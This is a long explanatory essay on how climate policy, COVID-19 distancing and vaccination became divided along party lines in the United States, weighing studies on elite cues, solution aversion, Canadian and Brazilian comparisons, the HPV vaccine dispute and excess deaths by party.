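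The timing of the think tanks' publications also doesn't show whether they persuaded Republican politicians or supplied arguments for a position the politicians had already chosen. The first skeptical document on climate change from a major conservative think tank came out in 1991, before Clinton and Gore took office. But the think tanks published fewer than ten such documents a year, most of them from a single institute, until 1996 and 1997. By then, Republicans had controlled Congress for at least a year.

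### Did Republicans object to the remedy?

People may also deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solutions. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this "solution aversion" in a 2014 paper. Participants in their study read about one of two remedies for climate change, then said whether they agreed with a scientific forecast of rising temperatures. Among Republicans, 55 percent agreed when the remedy relied on the free market, but only 22 percent did when it relied on government regulation. The remedy made little difference to Democrats' answers.

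Similarly, liberals who favored gun control took violent burglaries less seriously when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

This explanation fits the history well. Republicans accepted climate science while treaties required little of them, and many stopped accepting it after Democrats proposed energy taxes and binding limits. It also fits recent opinion. Among people who think climate change is doing at least some harm, 80 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans told Kennedy and Pula that the federal government could do a lot to reduce its effects. This was the widest partisan gap for any group in the survey. More than half of these Republicans thought that energy companies and large technology companies could do a lot.

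But Reagan's voters also disliked regulation, and they did not turn against environmental spending. Every senator who voted on the Montreal Protocol supported it, even though it was international regulation of an industry. So an aversion to regulation can explain the split only if something made it matter more in the 1990s. The most likely reasons are the much higher cost of reducing carbon emissions and the close association of the remedies with Clinton and Gore.

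People's support for a climate policy depends partly on who proposes it, even when they agree about the problem. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found in national surveys from 2014 and 2016 that most Republicans believed in climate change, though less strongly than Democrats did. This is consistent with Pew's result, because a person can believe that the climate is changing without thinking that humans are mainly responsible. They also found, in an experiment and in interviews with four former members of Congress, that voters and politicians tended to support climate policies proposed by their own party. A carbon tax proposed by Republicans might therefore appeal to some voters who would reject the same tax from Democrats.

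### The Green New Deal

Republicans and Democrats divided over the Green New Deal in months rather than decades. Democrats in Congress proposed the plan, which combined clean energy with public investment and guaranteed jobs, in the winter of 2018–19. Abel Gustafson and colleagues (2019) first asked registered voters about it in December 2018, when most had heard nothing about it, and described the plan without mentioning that Democrats were behind it. Nearly two-thirds of Republicans and more than 90 percent of Democrats supported it.

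By April 2019, fewer than half of Republicans supported the Green New Deal, while Democratic support was still very high. Republicans who had heard a lot about the plan were the most opposed to it, and those who often watched Fox News had heard the most.

In those four months, Republicans learned who was proposing the plan, heard their own leaders attack it and learned more about what it contained. Any of these could have changed their minds. *'The Green New Deal' as partisan cue* (McConnell, 2022) isolated the effect of the plan's name in an experiment with 1,203 residents of the rural West. It found strong evidence that the name worked as a party cue because people associated it so closely with Democrats. Combining climate policy with social and economic programs might make it more popular, as some researchers had suggested, but even a popular set of policies can lose bipartisan support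 once people connect its name with one party.

The early support should not count for too much, though, because people who have just heard of a plan for clean energy and jobs can easily say they like it. Many Republicans would probably have changed their minds if they had learned its cost from a source they trusted, even if they had never learned who proposed it.

### Could environmentalists have kept Republicans on their side?

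Some of the blame may belong to environmentalists. In the early 1990s most conservative think tanks had no public position on climate change, and a Republican president had just supported a climate treaty. Environmental groups could have looked for allies among conservatives and Republicans, but the argument goes that they attached themselves to Gore and other Democrats instead. In 1992, the Sierra Club and other groups that had mostly stayed out of party politics endorsed the Clinton campaign.

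The best evidence that the American split over climate change was avoidable comes from other countries. In 2021, the Pew Research Center asked people in 17 advanced economies whether they would change how they lived to reduce climate change. In seven of them, people on the left and right did not differ significantly. The gap was widest in the United States, where it was almost twice as large as the next largest. France and South Korea have bitter party politics but almost no division on this question.

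It is much less clear that American environmentalists could have prevented the division. Clinton and Gore, who proposed the energy tax and negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, were politicians with other aims, not representatives of the environmental movement. There is also little evidence that Republican leaders or conservative think tanks would have welcomed an approach from environmentalists, or that environmentalists failed to try. The movement could not create a Republican with Gore's expertise and interest. Gore had been the leading voice on climate change in Congress since the early 1980s, when the issue did not divide the public, so his involvement alone can't have caused the division.

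A conflict of interest may have made some division unavoidable. Fossil-fuel companies could accept a treaty without binding limits, but not easily one that required large emissions cuts. Once governments proposed such cuts, the companies had to fight them, and the party friendlier to business was their natural ally. This would explain why the division came in the 1990s and not earlier. France and South Korea produce very little oil or gas, so their example may show only that agreement is easier where few voters and companies depend on selling fossil fuels.

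Environmentalists probably had some influence over how wide the partisan gap became, but less over whether it opened. For example, they could have chosen less partisan messengers than Gore, and Merkley and Stecula's experiment suggests that this would have helped. To show that they could have prevented the split, one would need to name a Republican leader who was willing to support costly emissions limits in about 1993 and whom environmentalists turned away.

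### What partisanship did to climate policy

Partisanship also arguably did not help the environmental movement. Congress passed many more major environmental laws in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s than in later decades. In the 1970s and 1980s the Senate unanimously approved four international environmental treaties, but it never ratified four others that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001, including the Kyoto Protocol. Presidents have since relied on actions that their successors can undo. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement, Trump withdrew, Biden rejoined and Trump withdrew again.

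Partisanship is only one possible reason for the decline in lawmaking. Congress had already passed basic laws on air, water and waste by 1990 and didn't need to pass them again. The parties have also fought more over almost every issue since then, which would have made environmental laws harder to pass even if the environment had remained a shared concern.

Public opinion doesn't fully support the claim either. Concern about the climate was flat or falling when the parties first moved apart, but it later rose. Gallup found that the share of Americans who worry a great deal about climate change was usually in the low to mid 30s between 2009 and 2016. It has been at least 39 percent every year since and reached 44 percent in 2026. Democrats and independents account for the increase, which came while the parties were further apart than ever.

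The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 is the most important counterexample. It provided roughly $370 billion for clean energy and other climate measures, mostly through tax credits, and was the largest climate law in American history. Every Republican in Congress who voted on it opposed it, and the Senate passed it 51 to 50 with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking the tie. Before then, as Gazmararian, Mildenberger and Tingley (2023) point out, leaders had largely failed to turn public support for climate action into meaningful policy, even though 69 percent of registered voters favored a complete move to clean energy by 2050. Democrats passed the law because their own voters and activists had made climate change a priority, a commitment that had grown as the issue became partisan.

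The law's main provisions lasted less than three years. In July 2025, Republicans passed a budget law that ended the tax credits for electric cars that September and set early deadlines for new wind and solar projects. The Senate vote was again 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. Both parties had used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority pass certain laws, so neither needed the other's votes. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) describes a rapid reversal of Biden-era and older policies to promote clean technology and lower emissions.

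In 2024, eighteen House Republicans, many with new clean-energy factories in their districts, asked their leaders not to repeal all of the law's energy credits. Yet all but two House Republicans voted for the 2025 cuts. Congress kept credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and grid batteries, and it could not take back money that companies had already received. The law therefore still brought a gain, though a much smaller one than its supporters had expected.

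It is also unclear what climate advocates would have won if the issue had stayed bipartisan. The parties had once agreed to support clean air, but in the Byrd-Hagel vote they agreed to reject costly limits. If neither party had made climate change its own cause, Congress might have passed modest laws that lasted, or none at all.

Republicans and Democrats could still agree on modest climate measures in 2022. Five weeks after Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act, the Senate voted 69 to 27 for the Kigali Amendment, with 21 Republicans in favor. The amendment added hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, to the Montreal Protocol. American manufacturers supported it because they already made replacements for these gases.

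## How did pandemic measures divide the parties within weeks?

COVID-19 divided Democrats and Republicans in about nine weeks, while climate change took years. A member of Congress first tweeted about the disease on January 17, 2020. By March 20, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say they were avoiding gatherings and keeping away from other people. Researchers have daily records of politicians' posts and daily phone data on how far people traveled, so they can compare a leader's message with what people did over the next few days, which nobody can do for the climate debates of the 1990s.

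### From January to May 2020

In January, the Trump administration compared the virus to seasonal flu and said it was under control. Members of Congress from the two parties at first wrote about it in similar ways, but their messages became easier to tell apart by party in February, while the outbreak was still mostly abroad. Late that month, California health officials found the first American case of community spread, an infection with no known link to travel. Democrats in Congress had already been tweeting about the virus more than Republicans, and the difference then grew.

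Trump both stressed the danger of the virus and dismissed it, often in the same week. On March 10 he said that the virus would go away, and three days later he declared a national emergency. States began to close schools and tell people to stay at home.

Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky (2021) surveyed 3,000 American adults between March 20 and 23 for *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes in the early stages*. The gaps in the table are adjusted for respondents' age, gender, race, marital status, income, education, state and how urban their county was.

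| What people said they had done | All respondents | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Washed hands more often | 85% | 9 points |
| Avoided gatherings | 77% | 12 points |
| Avoided contact with others | 66% | 17 points |
| Looked for information about COVID-19 | 55% | 19 points |
| Bought hand sanitizer | 41% | 8 points |
| Quarantined themselves | 36% | 12 points |
| Changed travel plans | 33% | 6 points |
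| Visited a doctor | 5% | No clear difference |

Most of these gaps were larger than those between college and high school graduates, or between families earning $150,000 and $50,000. Travel was the exception, because richer people were much more likely to have changed their plans.

Phone data also showed less distancing in Republican areas, so the gap was not only in what people said. People may still have exaggerated in either direction to sound like good Democrats or good Republicans.

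Democrats and Republicans still agreed on many measures. Gadarian and colleagues found no partisan difference in support for restricting domestic travel or for letting state governments lead the response. In other polls that month, more than 80 percent of Republicans favored closing schools and limiting large gatherings, about 10 points below the share of Democrats. In early April, a Fox News poll found that 86 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans wanted a national stay-at-home order.

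On April 16, the White House published guidelines that let governors decide how quickly to reopen their states. The next day, Trump tweeted calls for the "liberation" of three states whose Democratic governors had issued stay-at-home orders. By late May, when American deaths passed 100,000, reopening and masks had become partisan disputes as well. The partisan gap did not close between April 2020 and February 2021, according to phone locations and 13,334 survey responses analyzed in *A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023).

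### Guessing a politician's party from a tweet

Green, Edgerton and colleagues (2020), in *Elusive consensus*, measured how quickly members of Congress split. They built a computer program that predicted an author's party from a tweet's words and date. It was right for 76 percent of the 30,887 tweets members sent about COVID-19 between January 17 and March 31, according to Grabmeier (2020), in *Twitter posts reveal polarization in Congress on COVID-19*.

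The program's accuracy measures polarization because it can beat chance only if the parties write differently. The word "health", for example, appeared in 26 percent of Democratic tweets and 15 percent of Republican ones. Suppose someone reads 100 tweets from each party and guesses "Democrat" whenever that word appears and "Republican" whenever it doesn't. She will be right about 26 of the Democratic tweets and 85 of the Republican ones, or 55.5 percent of the total, slightly better than the 50 percent expected from random guessing. A program that uses many words can do much better.

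A coin toss is probably too easy a standard, though, because Democrats sent 19,803 of the tweets and Republicans sent 11,084. Always guessing "Democrat" would have been right 64 percent of the time, and the program made about a third fewer mistakes than that.

The program did poorly in the first full week after January 17, so there was little polarization then. Its accuracy peaked in the week beginning February 9, fell slightly in early to mid-March, and rose again in late March while the parties argued over economic relief. By this measure, 69 percent of members wrote more like their own party than any member of the other party did.

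Democrats wrote more about public health and American workers, while Republicans wrote more about China, business and national unity, and described the pandemic as a war. These differences in wording don't necessarily mean the parties took different positions, since a politician could urge people to stay at home in a tweet about either unity or health. The February peak may only reflect that Republicans were discussing a Chinese outbreak and Democrats a health threat. The difference in how much each party said about the pandemic may have mattered more to voters, because a Republican who followed the news heard warnings mainly from Democrats, as with climate change.

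Congressional Facebook posts also differed by party. In *Meaningful messaging*, Box-Steffensmeier and Moses (2021) used software to score how positive or negative the words in each post were. The study covered all 12,031 posts about the pandemic between March and October 2020, according to Ohio State News' *Even on Facebook, COVID-19 polarized members of U.S. Congress* (2021). Democrats posted more often than Republicans, an average of 26 times compared with 18, and their tone was more negative. It moved sharply away from the Republicans' tone after milestones such as the 100,000th death.

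Tone is a limited measure of disagreement about the virus, because many of the negative Democratic posts criticized the Trump administration, as an opposition party might in any crisis. The software also rated a guide to staying healthy as positive and a request to wear a mask as neutral, although both gave the same kind of advice.

*Partisan Differences in Twitter Language Among US Legislators During the COVID-19 Pandemic* compared more than 300,000 tweets from January to October 2020. Democrats wrote more about testing, public health guidelines and racial disparities in care. Republicans wrote more about hospital equipment and vaccine development, although vaccination later became a Democratic cause.

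### Three tweets about three states

These studies describe what politicians said but don't measure whether it changed anyone's behavior. The best evidence on that comes from April 17, when Trump posted "LIBERATE MINNESOTA", "LIBERATE MICHIGAN" and "LIBERATE VIRGINIA" within a few minutes to more than 80 million followers. Three days earlier, he had said that some of the governors were his friends.

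Trump had named only three states, so Dickson and Hobolt (2024), in *Elite Cues and Noncompliance*, compared movement there with movement in other states that also had stay-at-home orders, before and after the tweets. This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose travel in Republican counties went from 40 to 36 percent below normal in the three named states, and from 39 to 37 percent below normal in the others. Travel rose by 4 points in the named states and by 2 points elsewhere. The 2-point rise elsewhere reflects changes common to all the states, such as the weather or people's patience, so the estimated effect of the tweets is only the other 2 points.

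Dickson and Hobolt used a more elaborate version of this calculation, with phone data from Meta, Facebook's parent company. One measure tracked how far people traveled, and the other tracked the share who stayed in one place all day. Both measures record changes from normal levels, so the figures are probably percentage points.

| Estimated effect of the tweets | All counties | Republican counties | Democratic counties |
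|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | +1.7 | +2.2 | −0.5 |
| Staying in one place all day | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.0 |

About one more person in a hundred left home each day in Republican counties. Neither estimate for Democratic counties is distinguishable from zero, so there is no clear sign of backlash. These estimates are less precise, however, than those for Republican counties.

Movement in the Republican counties rose for four days, and by April 22 it was no longer higher than in Republican counties elsewhere. The effect may have lasted longer than this suggests. *Elite Cues and Noncompliance* reports some evidence that the difference closed because people in other states began to move more, not because people in the three states began staying home again. Republicans in other states had also seen the tweets, so the comparison measures only the extra effect of having one's own state named. The total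 effect could have been larger.

The method works only if movement in the three states would otherwise have followed the same path as elsewhere. Dickson and Hobolt found no difference in trends before April 17. Cases, deaths, protests, arrests and movement in the previous week did not predict which states Trump would name. They also ran the same test on 49 other occasions that month when he mentioned a state on Twitter, and the results looked mostly like chance.

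Three states is a small sample, and Trump did not choose them at random. Protesters had gathered at Michigan's capitol two days before the tweets, so he may have been joining a movement that was already growing. Minnesota's governor allowed golf courses and marinas to reopen on April 18, which would have increased travel there whatever Trump said. No effect appeared in Democratic counties, which makes these explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out. Rural counties have more Republicans and more lakes, so reopening marinas could have increased travel mainly in Republican counties.

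Arrests of white Americans for assault, disorderly conduct and vandalism also rose in the three states, by about three a day in each, while arrests of other Americans did not. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence on movement, because race is a crude substitute for party and the increase was clearly more than chance on only one day, April 19.

### Governors and a president in Brazil

Grossman and colleagues (2020) used phone data from March 2020 to study governors' recommendations to stay at home. These recommendations reduced travel even before any legal order, and by about as much as the orders themselves did. Their effect was larger in Democratic counties than in Republican ones.

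Democratic counties responded more strongly to Republican governors than to Democratic ones, and the difference between Democratic and Republican counties was wider under Republican governors. This doesn't fit the idea that people simply follow their own party's leaders, which would predict that Republican counties responded best to Republican governors. A warning from a Republican governor may have been more believable because it was surprising, as the signal account of party cues predicts. Republican voters were also hearing from Trump, whose doubts may have influenced them more than a governor's advice.

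Trump's messages seem to have had an effect before April 17 as well. According to Dickson and Hobolt, Bisbee and Lee (2022) found that movement in Republican-leaning counties rose when he tweeted against lockdowns. But he may have sent those tweets when his supporters were already tired of lockdowns, which is harder to rule out when a message goes to the whole country.

In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro dismissed the danger of the virus in March 2020, while most state governors were imposing restrictions. Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata used data from about 60 million phones to compare towns by how strongly they supported him. After he spoke against isolation, people in towns that supported him distanced less than people in other towns. The effect was concentrated in places with more local media, more active Twitter accounts and more evangelical Christians, an important part of his base.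 The link with media access suggests that his supporters were responding to what he said, and not only to local conditions.

### Were leaders really the cause?

The virus reached large, Democratic-leaning cities such as Seattle and New York early. People there had more to fear and lived closer together, so some partisan gap would have opened even without cues from politicians. To test whether where people lived explained the gap, Gadarian and colleagues controlled for local deaths, local restrictions and how urban each person's county was. The partisan differences did not consistently disappear. They also used a statistical procedure to find the best predictors of 38 behaviors and opinions, and it selected party more often than any other factor.

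Their measures of place were coarse, since a county can contain both crowded apartments and large houses. But other evidence also suggests that local danger was not the main cause. Fan and colleagues found that the gap persisted even among people at higher risk of dying from the disease. And a state's population density changes too slowly to explain why movement rose just after Trump's tweets.

Republicans did respond to danger. Barbalat and Franck (2022), in *Association of Republican partisanship with US citizens' mobility*, found that people in Republican areas moved around relatively less as deaths rose and relatively more as restrictions tightened. This looks partly like dislike of the restrictions themselves, and dislike of proposed remedies also helps explain Republican opinion on climate change. A Republican who took the virus seriously might still have resented an order to close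 his shop. Financial loss alone doesn't explain the gap between the parties, though. In a survey of 6,383 American adults described in *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, party predicted people's sense of threat and support for restrictions better than losing a job or wages did.

Which party worries more about a disease seems to depend partly on who is in charge of fighting it, much as concern about the budget deficit does. Gadarian and colleagues note that Republicans reported more concern than Democrats about Ebola when Barack Obama was president. Republicans may have already distrusted scientists and health agencies before COVID-19, which could explain part of the gap, but a general distrust of health experts would not predict their greater concern about Ebola.

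News coverage is the hardest rival explanation to separate from party cues, because most people hear their leaders through the news. The partisan gap in March remained after Gadarian and colleagues controlled for the news people followed, which is evidence against the idea that Republicans behaved differently only because they watched Fox News.

What people heard on Fox News still mattered. Bursztyn and colleagues (2020) compared places where viewers preferred Sean Hannity's program with places where they preferred Tucker Carlson's. Both hosts were conservatives on the same network, but Carlson warned about the virus weeks earlier. Differences in the popularity of the two programs predicted differences in COVID-19 outcomes. Commentators are elites too, so this result extends the cue explanation beyond politicians. It also means that Republican voters did not have to follow politicians if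 a trusted conservative told them something else.

Trump later gave a cue in the other direction when he unexpectedly endorsed masks in July 2020. In a survey that followed the same people over time, Republicans' mask use rose enough to close about 40 percent of the gap with Democrats. His endorsement may not explain the whole increase, because cases were also rising that summer and mask use rose more among people more exposed to them.

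### Why endorsement experiments found so little

If leaders had this much influence, experiments should be able to detect it. Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky (2021) tested this in *Partisan endorsement experiments do not affect mass opinion on COVID-19*, again with 3,000 people, between March 21 and 23, 2020. Everyone read a warning about the virus from the federal public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control (CDC). Some also read that the agency had the support of Democrats in Congress, Republicans in Congress or both, while the rest read nothing about the parties. Some were also told that Trump had called the disease "very mild" for many people.

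None of this reliably changed people's trust in eight agencies and officials or their views on twenty policies. Neither Republicans nor Democrats responded more to endorsements from their own party. Another experiment that month, *Partisanship and public opinion of COVID-19*, had 1,587 people answer questions about Trump and the virus either before or after giving their own views. Answering the Trump questions first did not widen the partisan gap.

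Pepinsky (2022) wrote in *Elite Endorsement Experiments about COVID-19* that such experiments generally found no effect, and that some could rule out a large one.

Gadarian and colleagues suspect that people had already heard so much about the virus, much of it contradictory, that another sentence made no difference. By late March 2020, almost all the people who read nothing about Trump in the experiment had already heard from him. But the researchers found no effect among either people who followed the news closely or those who didn't. If earlier exposure were the whole explanation, the less attentive group should have been easier to sway.

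The experiment's design is probably part of the reason. The endorsements were of the CDC, but most questions were about policies they did not mention, such as quarantines and interest rates. A Republican who was told that his party supported the CDC was not told whether the party wanted to cancel public events. Most party-cue experiments tell people where a party stands on the policy itself. A later experiment in seven countries did this for pandemic policies and found that the source of a proposal affected people's support for it.

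The experiment was also too small to detect modest effects within one party. About 200 Republicans probably read each version of the endorsement. With groups that size and a typical spread of answers, a difference has to reach roughly 6 percent of the scale to be statistically significant, or about 9 percent under the strict correction Gadarian and colleagues applied for testing many questions. The experiment would usually have missed the 3-point effect found on issues where people already know the parties' positions. Under the strict correction, it would often have missed the average effect of 8 points too.

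The one hint of an effect was that Republicans who read Trump's remark reported less concern about the virus, but the researchers had not planned to test this, so it could be chance. Ten later experiments, run over two years with about 85,000 people, had more mixed results. Some endorsements polarized people according to how they felt about the endorser, while others had no effect or backfired.

The null results show that not every endorsement would have divided Americans in March 2020. They are compatible with the evidence from Trump's tweets, because those tweets reversed his policy of the day before, named particular places and came from the leader himself. An effect of one person in a hundred would also have been far too small for these experiments to detect.

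### Canada, where the parties agreed

Canadian party leaders did not take opposite sides on the virus during the same months. In *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues (2020) collected the tweets of 292 members of Canada's Parliament and read all 1,260 that mentioned COVID-19 up to March 28. Members of the three main parties urged social distancing and handwashing in roughly equal proportions. No member of any party wrote that the danger was exaggerated.

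The Canadian public mostly agreed across party lines too. Merkley and colleagues surveyed 2,499 Canadians in early April. After accounting for ideology and personal characteristics, they found no significant differences between Liberal, Conservative and New Democratic Party supporters in how serious they thought the virus was or how much they distanced. Across 87 municipalities, people searched Google for "coronavirus" about as often where the Conservatives were strong as where they were weak. In the United States, by contrast, searches for quarantine, social distancing, handwashing and masks were more common where Democrats had more support, according to *Impact of political partisanship on public interest in infection prevention measures*.

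Adjusting for ideology makes the Canadian parties look more alike, because Conservatives tend to be further right than Liberals. Merkley and colleagues say the differences between the parties were very small even before this adjustment. But ideology did matter. On a scale from 0 to 1, the most consistently left-wing Canadians rated the seriousness of the virus at 0.87 and the most consistently right-wing at 0.71. Left and right would therefore probably have differed somewhat in the United States even if Trump and the Democrats had said the same things. The disagreement between leaders may explain why a modest ideological difference became a large partisan one.

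Canada is limited evidence for this conclusion, because it differed from the United States in many other ways. Its parties' supporters disliked each other less, it had no equivalent of Fox News with a comparable audience, and it was not about to elect a national leader. Conservative premiers governed several provinces, including Ontario and Alberta, and imposed restrictions themselves, so a Conservative in Ontario who objected to the lockdown was objecting to his own party's government. Any of these differences could have kept the public united, and some could also have kept the leaders united.

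Agreement among voters could also have caused agreement among leaders. A Canadian Conservative leader who saw that nearly all his voters were frightened had little to gain by telling them not to be. That explanation works less well for the United States, where large majorities of Republicans supported restrictions in March and early April, but Trump attacked the restrictions anyway.

Brazil strengthens the comparison somewhat, because President Bolsonaro also played down the virus and his supporters also practiced less social distancing. But Bolsonaro resembled Trump in so many ways that Brazil doesn't show what would have happened under a different kind of leader. A better test would follow many countries through the whole pandemic and check whether supporters of different parties moved apart after their leaders did. The study by Merkley and colleagues ended in early April 2020, when Canadians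 had lived with restrictions for only a few weeks. They warned that the consensus might not survive as the economic costs grew.

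## How did vaccines become partisan, and did leaders' endorsements help?

In the 1990s, federal health officials recommended that all American children receive a vaccine against hepatitis B, a virus that can spread through sex and cause liver cancer. States began requiring it for school without a political fight. In 2006, officials recommended that girls receive a vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which also spreads through sex and is the main cause of cervical cancer. Dozens of states considered requiring it for school, but the legislation failed in all but one.

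### The quiet vaccine and the loud one

In *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*, Kahan (2013) argues that the difference was avoidable and traces it to two decisions by Merck, which made the HPV vaccine Gardasil. Merck asked for fast-track approval, which regulators reserve for treatments of serious diseases. Only women were known to face a serious enough risk, so the vaccine was introduced for girls only, and newspapers and magazines were soon asking whether it would encourage promiscuity. Merck then paid for a national campaign to persuade state legislatures to require the vaccine, because it wanted to establish Gardasil before a rival reached the market.

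| | Hepatitis B vaccine | HPV vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended for | Boys and girls | Girls aged 11 and 12 |
| Who considered school requirements | State health boards | State legislatures |
| How parents probably first heard of it | From their child's doctor | From news of a political dispute |
| Uptake | Over 90% of 13- and 14-year-olds during the HPV dispute | 33% of girls and 7% of boys had completed the series by 2013 |

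Health boards usually decide which vaccines schools require, and interest groups rarely lobby them. Most parents therefore hear about a new vaccine from a pediatrician they chose and trust. In experiments that Kahan describes, people with opposing cultural values disagreed more about the HPV vaccine when they saw signs of conflict between groups like theirs and others. Without those signs, people in every group tended to trust experts.

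Merck also sought help from both political sides. The group it paid to lobby legislatures, Women in Government, was known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. Merck also gave campaign money to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who was popular with religious conservatives. Perry ordered schools to require the vaccine, but the Texas legislature overturned his order before anyone was vaccinated under it. Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, suggest that Merck may have hoped Perry's standing would win over religious conservatives. But reporters had discovered the donations, so his endorsement no longer looked independent.

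Kahan's comparison has only two cases, and the vaccines differed in other ways. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to child, so parents could accept the vaccine without thinking about their children's future sex lives. The partisan media were also smaller in the 1990s. But religious conservative groups had publicly promised not to oppose the HPV vaccine's approval as long as vaccination stayed voluntary, which suggests that the campaign to require it by law caused much of the dispute. The dispute didn't stop the vaccine for good, and by 2023 about three in five American teenagers were up to date with it.

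### Does political news make people distrust vaccines?

Fowler and Gollust (2015), in *The Content and Effect of Politicized Health Controversies*, measured news coverage of the HPV vaccine dispute in all fifty states and linked it to a national survey. Early stories said little about politics, but once politicians began to argue, later stories kept mentioning the dispute, even after states had turned to milder policies such as paying for the vaccine. People in states with more political coverage were less supportive of requiring the vaccine and of state immunization programs in general, and they had less confidence in doctors and the government.

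The news may not have caused these differences. A legislature is more likely to fight over a vaccine in a state where many people already dislike the idea, and the fight then produces political news. Fowler and Gollust therefore showed some respondents a story about the political conflict. Among people unlikely to have already heard about the conflict, the story clearly reduced confidence in doctors, but the evidence that it reduced support for immunization programs was marginal. They describe this second result more confidently in their summary for The Society Pages (2015) than in the paper. Stories about a purely medical disagreement did not make people distrustful.

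Other experiments also leave it unclear whether political controversy does wider damage. Gollust, Dempsey and colleagues (2010), in *Controversy undermines support for state mandates on the human papillomavirus vaccine*, found that news of the controversy over the HPV vaccine reduced support for requiring it, but not for immunization in general. In the summer of 2020, Fowler, Nagler and colleagues showed 3,012 Americans news articles about the HPV vaccine or masks for *Effects of politicized media coverage* (2022). Politicized versions of the articles made people more confused and upset but did not change their views on policy, perhaps because they had already heard a lot about both subjects.

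The dispute over requiring the HPV vaccine was also less clearly partisan than later vaccine disputes. It divided religious conservatives from people with more egalitarian views, but it also divided Republicans in Texas, where the Republican governor supported the requirement and the Republican-led legislature rejected it.

### A gap that opened before the vaccine existed

In May and June 2020, Americans' intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine were already strongly associated with their party, according to *Why are some people reluctant to be vaccinated for COVID-19?*. No vaccine was available until that December, so people could not have been reacting to how well the vaccines worked or how safe they were in use. A researcher who surveyed 4,998 Americans in five rounds between April and December wrote in the Anchorage Daily News that these intentions were volatile and shifted as party leaders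 disagreed about vaccines (*How political leaders could persuade more Americans to get a COVID-19 vaccination*, 2020).

Donald Trump gave cues both for and against vaccines. Before the pandemic, he tweeted that vaccines were dangerous. *Antecedents of Vaccine Hesitancy in WEIRD and East Asian Contexts* describes an experiment with 316 people in which his supporters became more hesitant about vaccines after reading those tweets, while a comparison group read his tweets about golf. But in 2020 his administration paid companies to develop COVID-19 vaccines quickly, and he wanted credit for them.

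That gave Democrats a reason for suspicion. In September 2020 Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for vice president, said she would not take Trump's word that a vaccine was safe. *Endorsements vs. information* reports an experiment from the following month. About two-thirds of the people who read no endorsement intended to get vaccinated. An endorsement from Trump lowered intentions by 9 points on average and widened the difference between the parties. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised intentions by 5.5 points, with no difference between the parties. When people saw both endorsements, Fauci's canceled the drop from Trump's.

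After Trump lost the 2020 election, the Biden administration ran most of the vaccination campaign. By October 2021, 91 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans had received a vaccine, according to figures cited in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023). Republicans made up 60 percent of the unvaccinated. Age, education, income and race also affected who got vaccinated, but the gap between the parties was the largest. Most Republicans got vaccinated even though many of their leaders had played down the virus or repeated false claims about the vaccine's dangers.

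### Deaths among Republicans and Democrats

By early fall 2021, counties that had voted heavily for Trump had COVID-19 death rates nearly three times as high as those that had voted heavily for Biden. But the two groups of counties also tend to differ in age, income and access to hospitals, and a county's death rate doesn't show which of its residents died.

*Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters* (Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz, 2023) avoided part of this problem by linking death records in Florida and Ohio to individual voters' party affiliation in 2017. It used deaths in 2018 and 2019 to estimate how many people in each party, age group and county would have died without the pandemic. Excess deaths are those above that number. The table shows excess deaths as a percentage of expected deaths, with the difference between the parties adjusted for age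 and state.

| Period | Republicans | Democrats | Republicans minus Democrats (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to March 2021, before all adults could get a vaccine | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 points (−2.5 to 0.3) |
| April to December 2021, after all adults could get one | 25.8% | 18.1% | 7.7 points (6.0 to 9.3) |

In the second period, about 126 Republicans died for every 100 who would normally have died, compared with about 118 Democrats. The Republican excess death rate was 43 percent higher than the Democratic one.

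The timing and geography of the gap in deaths between the parties both fit the explanation that vaccination made the difference. The gap was largest in counties with low vaccination rates and almost absent in those with the highest. Poor health or a lack of insurance could also cause more deaths in one party, but these problems already existed in 2020, when there was no clear gap. To explain the later gap, they would have to have become more dangerous in 2021, perhaps because of the Delta variant.

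However, Wallace and colleagues didn't know who had been vaccinated or what anyone had died of. Their records covered about 83.5 percent of American deaths, and deaths could be missing more often for one party. The gap was mainly in Ohio, while Florida's was smaller and generally not statistically significant, so the result may not apply to the whole country. The two states also defined party differently, by registration in Florida and by recent voting in party primaries in Ohio, so the Ohio data probably picked out more committed partisans.

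The results by age are also puzzling. Over the whole pandemic, Republicans had more excess deaths among people aged 75 and older, but Democrats had more among those aged 65 to 74. An earlier version of the paper, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, put the gap after vaccines became available at 10.4 percentage points, or 153 percent of the Democratic excess. The revised version still finds a higher Republican excess in that period, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the data and the estimate of normal deaths. Differences in vaccination probably led to more Republican deaths, though this study can't show how many.

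### Could Republican leaders persuade Republicans?

If party cues helped open the gap in vaccination, cues from Republican leaders might help close it. *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (Pink, Chu and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans in the spring of 2021. One group saw Republican politicians, including Trump, endorse the vaccine, another saw Democrats, including Biden, endorse it, and a third saw neither.

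Reported intentions to get vaccinated were 5.7 percent higher among Republicans who saw their own party's endorsement than in the third group, and 7 percent higher than among people who saw the Democratic one. This effect is within the usual range for a party cue. The Democratic endorsement also produced some backlash. Republicans who saw it had more negative attitudes toward the vaccine and were less likely to say they would encourage others to get it.

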